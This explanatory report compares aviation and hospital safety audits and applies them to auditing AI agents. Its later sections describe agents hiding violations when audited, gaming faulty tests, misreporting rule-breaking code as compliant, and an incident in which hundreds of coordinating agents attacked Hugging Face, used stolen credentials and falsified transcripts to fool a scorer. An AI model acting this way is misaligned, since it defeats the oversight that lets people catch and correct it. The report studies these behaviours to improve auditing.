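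Around 5% of flights had an unstable approach, in which the aircraft was outside the set limits for a safe landing. Crews abandoned only about one in 20 of those landings. Anyone who looked only at outcomes would have missed the problem when the landing was successful.

The audits also found that crews made more unintentional errors on flights where they deliberately broke rules. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flights with no deliberate violations averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. The number of threats was about the same in all three groups, so harder conditions probably don't explain the difference. The figures don't show whether breaking rules caused the other errors or whether less careful crews were more likely to do both.

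### Which method finds new kinds of error?

Airlines also use two continuous sources of information. In flight data monitoring, software checks data from the aircraft against preset limits, such as those for landing speed. In voluntary reporting, staff describe problems themselves. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (FAA, 2020), encourages such reports to help find possible causes of accidents before one happens.

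The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) compares these sources with LOSA:

| Method | What it covers | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | Data from routine flights, collected daily | Shows how often and where aircraft exceed a limit | Doesn't show what the crew was doing, or errors that exceed no limit |
| Voluntary reporting | Events that staff notice and choose to report | Gives the crew's explanation | Misses unnoticed errors and accepted shortcuts |
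| LOSA | A sample of ordinary flights, usually every few years | Shows errors and recoveries in context | Usually misses rare events |

The clearest example of finding a missing control comes from LOSA. Continental Airlines held the first full LOSA in 1996 and learned that it had no clear guidelines on when a crew should abandon a landing. Flight data could have shown unstable approaches, but not that crews lacked guidance. Crews that landed safely would have had little reason to report the lack of guidance.

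Flight data monitoring is the least likely of the three to reveal a new class of error by itself, because someone has to choose its limits beforehand. An unexpected cluster of readings outside those limits can still lead investigators to a new class. Voluntary reports can describe anything a person notices, so they can reveal rare problems that a small audit would miss. ICAO says that accident investigation remains the way to uncover unforeseen technical failures and bizarre events. Neither regulator counts how many new classes each method has found, so this ranking is based on examples and on how the methods work.

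The FAA recommends that a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) cover at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft. If the flights are chosen at random, observers of 50 flights have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs on about one flight in 17, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs on one flight in 1,000. LOSA is therefore best at finding common errors that people have stopped noticing.

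One of LOSA's quality checks could also remove new kinds of error. If an observer records a missed announcement as a procedural error but the airline has no written rule requiring the announcement, the reviewers delete the entry. This keeps the error rate consistent with the airline's rules. But in a discovery audit, the absence of a rule may be the finding. LOSA partly avoids this problem by also counting decisions that add unnecessary risk, even when no procedure covers them. Auditors of agents should move entries without a matching rule to a separate list and ask whether a rule is needed.

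Analysts can also reread the observers' written accounts to look for a new concern when one arises. In *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) encourage observers who struggle with the codes to first write down what happened on the flight and code it later.

### How the Global Trigger Tool works

Hospitals can't easily put an observer beside every patient in a sample, so many audit medical records instead. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool to measure harm from medical care. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an antidote, a sudden order to stop a medicine or a return to hospital within 30 days. The method has five steps:

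1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws 10 random records of adult patients who have gone home or died. It leaves out psychiatric and rehabilitation patients and usually stays under 24 hours.
2. Two trained reviewers, often nurses or pharmacists, look for triggers in the records. They spend no more than 20 minutes on each one.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further to see whether care harmed the patient. Low blood sugar, for example, counts as harm only if the patient had symptoms.
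4. The reviewers agree on their findings, and a physician confirms each case of harm and its severity.
5. The hospital plots the rate of harm over time.

The monthly figure is imprecise because it comes from 20 records. If 30% of patients suffer harm, the 95% range for one month's estimate is roughly 10% to 50%. After a year and 240 records, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. The tool is designed to track a common problem over many months rather than to find a rare one quickly.

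### Three methods on the same patients

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the Global Trigger Tool with two common alternatives: voluntary reporting and the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches the diagnosis codes hospitals assign when patients leave. The study covered 795 randomly chosen patients at three large US hospitals in October 2004.

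At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed the patients' complete files. The researchers used that review to estimate each method's sensitivity (the share of harmed patients it flagged) and specificity (the share of unharmed patients it did not flag).

| Method | Cases of harm found at three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
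| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reporting | 4 | 0% | 100% |

The three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so neglect is an unlikely explanation for there being only four reports. Together, the methods found harm in about a third of hospital stays. The gap between record review and reporting is far too large to be due to chance.

The exact figures warrant more caution. IHI partly funded the study, and all its authors had ties to the institute. The fuller review also relied on records, so harm that nobody wrote down would not count as a miss by the Trigger Tool. The three methods' counts add up to exactly the combined total of 393, which implies that no two methods found the same case. That would be surprising for methods applied to the same patients, and the article doesn't explain it.

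If the counts are right, the Trigger Tool found only four of the eight cases in which a patient died, and the automatic indicators found the other four. A method can find far more cases overall and still miss some of the worst, which is a good reason to keep incident reports and automatic alerts alongside an audit.

The study also tested a broader set of diagnosis codes at one hospital. This longer list of known warning signs found many more of the harmed patients than the standard indicators did (a sensitivity of 46.6%, compared with 5.8%), but it also raised more false alarms, with specificity falling to 90.1%.

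### Do triggers lead reviewers only to known harms?

IHI developed its triggers from published research on harm in hospitals and adjusted them after tests in hundreds of hospitals. The triggers give reviewers a good chance of finding familiar problems, but may draw their attention away from unfamiliar ones. The time limit adds to this risk because reviewers don't read long records in full.

Resar's *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* reports that about 80% of the harm reviewers find has an associated trigger. Reviewers can notice the other 20% in discharge codes or by chance while turning pages. Triggers therefore don't completely limit what reviewers find, but these percentages cover only the harm they found, so they don't show how much untriggered harm reviewers missed.

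The tool's scope excludes near misses and, as far as possible, harm from care that staff failed to give. For example, it includes a brain bleed caused by a blood thinner that doctors gave, but not a stroke in a patient whose high blood pressure they failed to treat. An agent audit with the same rule would include a payment sent twice but leave out an invoice that the agent never paid.

Resar reports high agreement between reviewers on training records, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the tool's reliability excellent. Reviewers may agree less on ordinary records than on ones prepared for training. Even reviewers who agree could miss the same things, because they look for the same triggers. A New Zealand review of the evidence, *The Global Trigger Tool*, concludes that nobody can reliably establish the accuracy of trigger tools, because there is no true standard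 to compare them with.

Still, unlike a scanner for one known error, many medical triggers can point to harm whatever its cause. An antidote or a return to hospital is a sign that someone is dealing with harm. The invoice company could look for similar signs: a reversed payment, a restored file, an apology to a supplier or an employee redoing the agent's work. These could lead reviewers to a cause that nobody had described. They would not reveal harm that nobody had noticed, so the company should also read some sessions without any trigger.

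### Did the audits reduce harm?

The best evidence from aviation comes from repeat audits. ICAO gives results from an unnamed airline that pioneered LOSA, almost certainly Continental:

| Measure | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that crews noticed and corrected | 15% | 55% |
| Checklist errors | 25% | 15% |
| Approaches that failed the stability criteria | 34.2% | 13.1% |

After its 1996 audit, Continental formed committees on checklists and unstable approaches, rewrote procedures and changed its training. Its next audit, in 2000, found 70% fewer unstable approaches, according to an airline manager quoted by Klinect and colleagues.

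These are large improvements, but there was no comparison group of similar crews without the changes. The manual describes data from 100 flights. If each audit covered half of them and the percentages are shares of flights, chance could easily explain the fall in checklist errors, but it would be a much less plausible explanation for the fall in unstable approaches.

The definition of an unstable approach also changed. ICAO says that the 1998 criteria were stricter, which should have made the improvement look smaller, but also that the airline replaced its "perfect approach" limits with defined tolerances. Flight data monitoring, a separate source, showed a similar decline. The evidence suggests that the airline's response to the audit reduced unstable approaches. It doesn't show an effect on accidents, which are too rare for one airline to measure in a few years.

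An improvement can also be superficial. The FAA warns that crews may follow a checklist more closely after an audit without getting better at detecting errors, which is what the checklist is for. Similarly, the invoice agent could learn to write "account checked" before every retry without checking the account.

The evidence is weaker in medicine. Classen and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina hospitals that found a high rate of harm that didn't fall over time, despite notable efforts to make care safer. Measuring harm and trying to reduce it therefore don't guarantee progress. Audits could still be useful, because the hospitals may have chosen poor remedies or failed to carry them out.

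Harm remained common years later. In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023) reviewed a random sample of 2,809 stays at 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses looked for warning signs and other evidence of harm, and physicians confirmed the cases. Harm occurred in 23.6% of stays, and reviewers judged about a quarter of the 978 cases preventable. Preventable harm rated serious or worse occurred in 1.0% of stays.

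The 23.6% can't be compared directly with the one-third that Classen and colleagues found, because the hospitals and patients differed. Fierce Healthcare notes that a well-known 1991 Harvard study, which found 3.7%, used narrower criteria, so the gap between 3.7% and 23.6% doesn't show that care became much more dangerous.

The fields may differ partly because their audits record different things. The Trigger Tool counts harm but deliberately leaves out whether it was preventable and, mostly, what caused it. This makes the rate more consistent over time but gives a hospital little guidance on what to change. LOSA observers record the circumstances of each error and how the crew responded, which gives an airline more guidance. An agent audit needs both a stable count and a description of how the errors happened.

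### Cheap and nearly complete traces

Agent audits can be much larger than cockpit audits. An observer may spend three or four hours writing up one flight, and the LOSA Collaborative, which runs audits for airlines, tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. By 2018 it had helped collect 25,000 observations worldwide, according to AIN (2018). The invoice agent completes that many sessions in two and a half weeks, and its software records them automatically.

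Stored traces also preserve details that no reviewer thought important at the time. When the invoice company discovers unsafe retries, it can search old sessions for them. An airline can reread an observer's account but can't recover details the observer left out.

A 95% chance of seeing a double payment requires reading 2,995 traces, which would take one person about 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. AI reviewers can do much of this reading, but they may miss errors that nobody has described to them.

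An organisation with a lot of data may also be tempted to replace reading with automatic scores. Bates, who led the Massachusetts study, says in CRICO's *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions* that hospitals can now use electronic tools to measure harm for all patients. This is useful for known harms, but relying on a narrow list is dangerous. The Patient Safety Indicators can cover every patient with little effort, but they missed most of the harm that people found by reading records.

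Traces may leave out context that a human observer would notice. A LOSA observer hears the crew talk and can interview them during a quiet part of the flight. Classen and colleagues note that direct observation in hospitals finds more harm than record review because staff don't write everything down. An agent's trace may contain every tool call but end before a supplier complains, so the company needs to link it to later emails, refunds and bank records.

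### Copies that make the same mistakes

The FAA uses how common an error is to distinguish a crew's problem from a system's problem. If 5% of crews make the same error in a required announcement, those crews may need help, but if 50% make it, the procedure is probably at fault. Copies of an agent share a model and instructions, so even one unsafe retry is a reason to suspect a fault that affects them all.

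This makes errors easier to study and repair. The invoice company can replay a time-out 100 times and count how often the agent pays again, but an airline can't put the same crew through the same flight 100 times without the crew learning from it. The company can also fix every copy of its payment software with one correction, while Continental had to train all its pilots.

The same similarity weakens a protection that pilots have. Merritt and Klinect found that crews who monitor and cross-check each other well usually make fewer errors and handle them better. A second copy of the invoice agent gives much less protection, because it tends to miss the same errors as the first. The FAA recommends that 10–20% of LOSA observers come from outside the airline, because they notice problems that staff no longer see. For agents, the outsider could be a person, a different kind of model or a program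 that checks the bank's records.

Shared faults can also spread quickly. If the bank changes the wording of a reply and the agent misunderstands it, every copy could start making the same mistake that day, and reviewers would find no sign of it in the previous week's sample. Reading 50 sessions from one agent shows how a single model handles 50 situations, whereas observing 50 airline crews shows how 50 different groups of people handle their work.

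### Agents that change within weeks

A full LOSA takes 6 to 12 months from planning to report, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years. An agent's developer could replace the model several times before such an audit finished. The report might then include some errors that the new model no longer makes and omit others that it does make.

The Trigger Tool's schedule of small, regular samples suits agents better. The invoice company could read a random sample every week, mark each change of model or instructions on its chart, and read more sessions right after a change. It should also keep controls outside the model where possible, because a habit that one model learned in training may disappear when the company installs another. A bank that ignores payment requests with repeated references will still do so after the new model is installed.

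Rapid change makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. If double payments fall the week the company adds a control and installs a new model, the company can't tell which change helped. But software allows a better test than airlines or hospitals can usually run. The company can keep the model fixed and randomly assign half of its invoices to the new control, keeping every retry of an invoice in the same group.

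At the old rate, the half without the control would have about 20 double payments in four weeks, and the other half would have none if the control worked perfectly. Reviewers could then read random sessions from both groups, without knowing which was which, to see whether the control had caused other errors. This experiment would test whether acting on an audit reduced harm, which neither Continental's repeat audits nor the hospital studies could establish with confidence.

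## Can an audit be trusted when the agent or the company knows about it?

Pilots know when a LOSA observer is in the cockpit, and an AI agent may also learn that someone will read its trace. This makes little difference to honest mistakes. The invoice agent doesn't realise that it has paid twice, so it has nothing to hide. But if an agent recognises that an action is forbidden, such as switching off a test, knowing about the audit might lead it to behave better or to hide the evidence. The company that runs the agent may also have reasons to limit what an auditor sees.

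### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this problem in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). In their model, a provider sets the agent's objective, including any penalties, and decides when to inspect. The agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and can spend effort hiding a violation. According to Market Business News, Gans and Holden find that more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules hide their violations more thoroughly.

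A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a violation earns the agent b points, and the agent loses 100 points if an audit finds evidence of it. The company audits a share q of sessions. The agent can destroy the evidence with probability c, at a cost of 10c² points. Its expected gain from a violation is:

b − 100q(1 − c) − 10c²

The agent's best choice of c is 5q, capped at 1. Concealment is worth more to the agent when the company audits more often.

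| Share of sessions audited | A violation pays if it earns more than | Chance that the evidence survives | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 points | 75% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 7.5 points | 50% | 5% |
| 15% | 9.4 points | 25% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 10 points | 0% | 0% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% deters every violation worth between 4.4 and 7.5 points. At 20%, the audits catch nothing, but violations worth more than 10 points continue. A company that looked only at the number of violations caught would think it had solved the problem. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent can always give up 10 points to destroy all the evidence.

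The result changes if evidence always has some chance of surviving. Suppose the agent has at most a 50% chance of destroying it. If the company audits only 1% of sessions but sets a penalty of 10,000 points, the agent loses at least 50 points on average for each violation, which deters any violation that would gain it less than that.

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions:

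- Evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether its work will be audited.
- The provider can put strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

### Do these conditions hold for current agents?

The second condition is the easiest to meet. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out in *Blindfold* that a draw made after an action can't influence that action. The invoice company could choose its sample with a random number generator after the week ends. The agent may know the sampling rule, as long as it can't predict the draw.

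Some audits have to start earlier. For example, the company may not be allowed to store the data that a reviewer needs, so the review must happen while the agent is working. An agent that notices the review can then misbehave only in other sessions. If μ₁ is the violation rate in audited sessions and μ₀ the rate in the rest, a random sample gives an estimate of μ₁, but the true overall rate is qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀. The estimate is therefore too low by:

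(1 − q)(μ₀ − μ₁)

In an extreme simulation, Zhu and colleagues told an artificial agent which 20% of its sessions would be audited. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all sessions, but the audit's estimate of that rate was zero. Auditing more sessions would narrow the gap between the estimate and the actual rate, but wouldn't eliminate it.

Real models exploited such signals much less. When its task contained malicious text with instructions to look for a specific audit notice, GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate was 7.5 percentage points higher without the notice than with it. More general instructions had no effect. Zhu and colleagues also found that a silent review on their test system caused a delay that an agent could detect from timestamps, but they didn't show a real model exploiting it.

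Whether evidence survives depends largely on whether the agent can alter the company's records. Even if it can't, it can mislead a reviewer through what it writes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied cheating on coding tasks by agents that could not alter their logs. In 22% of reports, the agent described code that broke the rules as compliant, and in 33% of solutions, it disguised a special case as a general rule. The evidence was still in the code, but a reviewer who trusted the report would have missed it.

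The penalty condition fits current agents least well. A company that rents a model usually can't change its objective, and an agent loses no reward when someone finds a violation in last week's trace. The developer can penalise violations during training, but this may teach a model to stop mentioning them, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed.

Gans and Holden also consider tasks that can't be solved. An agent that gets credit only for finishing has no credit to lose on such a task, so it may take a forbidden shortcut rather than give up. Giving it credit for recognising that the task is impossible would change that. A company that can't change how its agents are trained can at least tell them that they may stop and report a problem.

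### What agents do when someone announces a review

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether an announcement reduces cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received 60 programming tasks, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The model always cheated by writing code to suit the faulty test. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the instructions.

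| Sentence added | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The model passed about as many of the ordinary, solvable tasks as before. The drops in cheating are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that the risk of detection caused them. The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the announcements may have worked mainly by reminding the model that cheating was unacceptable.

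Ghosh also tested whether the model had moved its cheating to where it might expect no one to look. Ghosh gave the model an extra tool and falsely assured it that nobody recorded or reviewed what it did there. The model cheated on four of the 60 tasks and never used the "private" tool to write the cheat. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a return to the original level of cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a rise halfway back to that level.

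In a smaller test, the model could edit the transcript that a reviewer would read. It did not try to in any of 40 sessions, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is 8.8%. All these results come from one model on short tasks.

An announcement can also distort an audit. Suppose a company told the agent about recording only in the 20% of sessions it audited, and the agent behaved as it did in Ghosh's test. The company would estimate that the agent cheated on 10% of such tasks, but the true figure would be about 31%. The company should make the announcement in every session or in none.

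People respond to audits too, and the strength of the evidence affects how they respond. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

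Hardly anyone evaded tax on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported, but evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit made people declare more of their self-reported income. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little left to correct. This fits the condition that evidence must survive, since an independent record prevented most evasion without an audit, and the threat of an audit helped where no such record existed. However, taxpayers face fines and remember past audits, so the size of their response is a poor guide to how agents will behave.

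### An incident that fits the model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

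The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, though OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. All the reasoning about deception that the investigators saw was aimed at the scorer rather than at people. This is close to what Gans and Holden predict, since expecting an inspection led the agents to put effort into concealment.

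The incident differs sharply from Ghosh's result, where no agent touched its transcript. The agents in the incident worked much longer, shared their discoveries and had strong reason to think an honest attempt would fail. Most were also copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered most.

### Who should carry out the audit?

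A company that audits its own agents knows the system well and can give reviewers full access, but it may lose customers or face legal trouble if they find something serious. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem but usually depends on the company for data.

The auditor's organisation is only one part of independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also considers whether the auditor and the agent share technology, and who controls the evidence. Its example is an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts. If an operator can rewrite the logs, even an honest auditor can't detect the change. If the auditor is an AI agent that shares a supplier and tools with the agent under review, the two could coordinate to suppress a finding. With separate suppliers, separate tools and protected records, the audit would reliably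 catch a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The paper reaches these conclusions by logical analysis and doesn't test them on real audits. Its protocol also requires a named person, never an AI system, to sign the result.

Companies can also adapt to outside monitoring. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* presents an economic model in which a firm caught by a regulator can redesign its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, extra monitoring may create more work for the regulator without reducing harm. An outside auditor who checks only a published list of errors could face the same problem. Random samples and open questions make it harder for a company to prepare for the audit.

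### How METR and Redwood investigated the attack

The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much an outside audit can depend on the company's choice of data. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 traces that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search favours traces with familiar signs, so the selected traces were a poor sampling frame for finding out what else the agents had done.

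The investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset and noted that it was incomplete. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces from agents that had used the main message board. After allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 traces in all, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The traces covered a little over 90%, because parts of many were missing. This check would miss agents that communicated only through other channels, but the investigators believe those channels carried a small minority of the messages.

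The agents had falsified about 7% of the traces in places, as far as the investigators could tell only in small experiments.

Many traces were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so people could not have read them all in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. It produced more than 1,000 pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One AI reviewer missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of traces that didn't exist.

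The AI reviewers tended to adopt the agent's viewpoint, which made at least one summary misleading. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

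GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. The investigators were therefore more independent than the model they used. Having another developer's model review the evidence would have been a useful check, although that model could share some of the same blind spots.

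### Did OpenAI have too much control?

OpenAI's terms are open to several objections. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These terms excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also weren't asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems.

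OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 to be quoted word for word in the public version. Readers therefore can't fully check how the investigators chose and interpreted their evidence.

Wijk and colleagues address part of this. They accepted no payment apart from the free credits, and they agreed at the start that they could describe the scope and terms. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They credit OpenAI with sharing more than 1,000 unredacted traces and widening the dataset at their request, and they consider the investigation a strong precedent.

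The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing the conflict helps readers judge the report, but the pressure will remain whenever a company can refuse the next audit.

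The terms matter less for the conclusion that the agents cooperated and tried to deceive the scorer. The messages and traces are strong evidence of this, because a biased selection of data could hardly have created thousands of such messages. As in any incident investigation, this evidence can't show how often the agents behave this way in general.

In July, METR had listed what an independent investigation after such an incident could cover. The OpenAI investigation left out three questions on that list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer the second question, investigators would need to run new experiments on the model responsible for most of the attack, but they could not because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access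 even for its own researchers.
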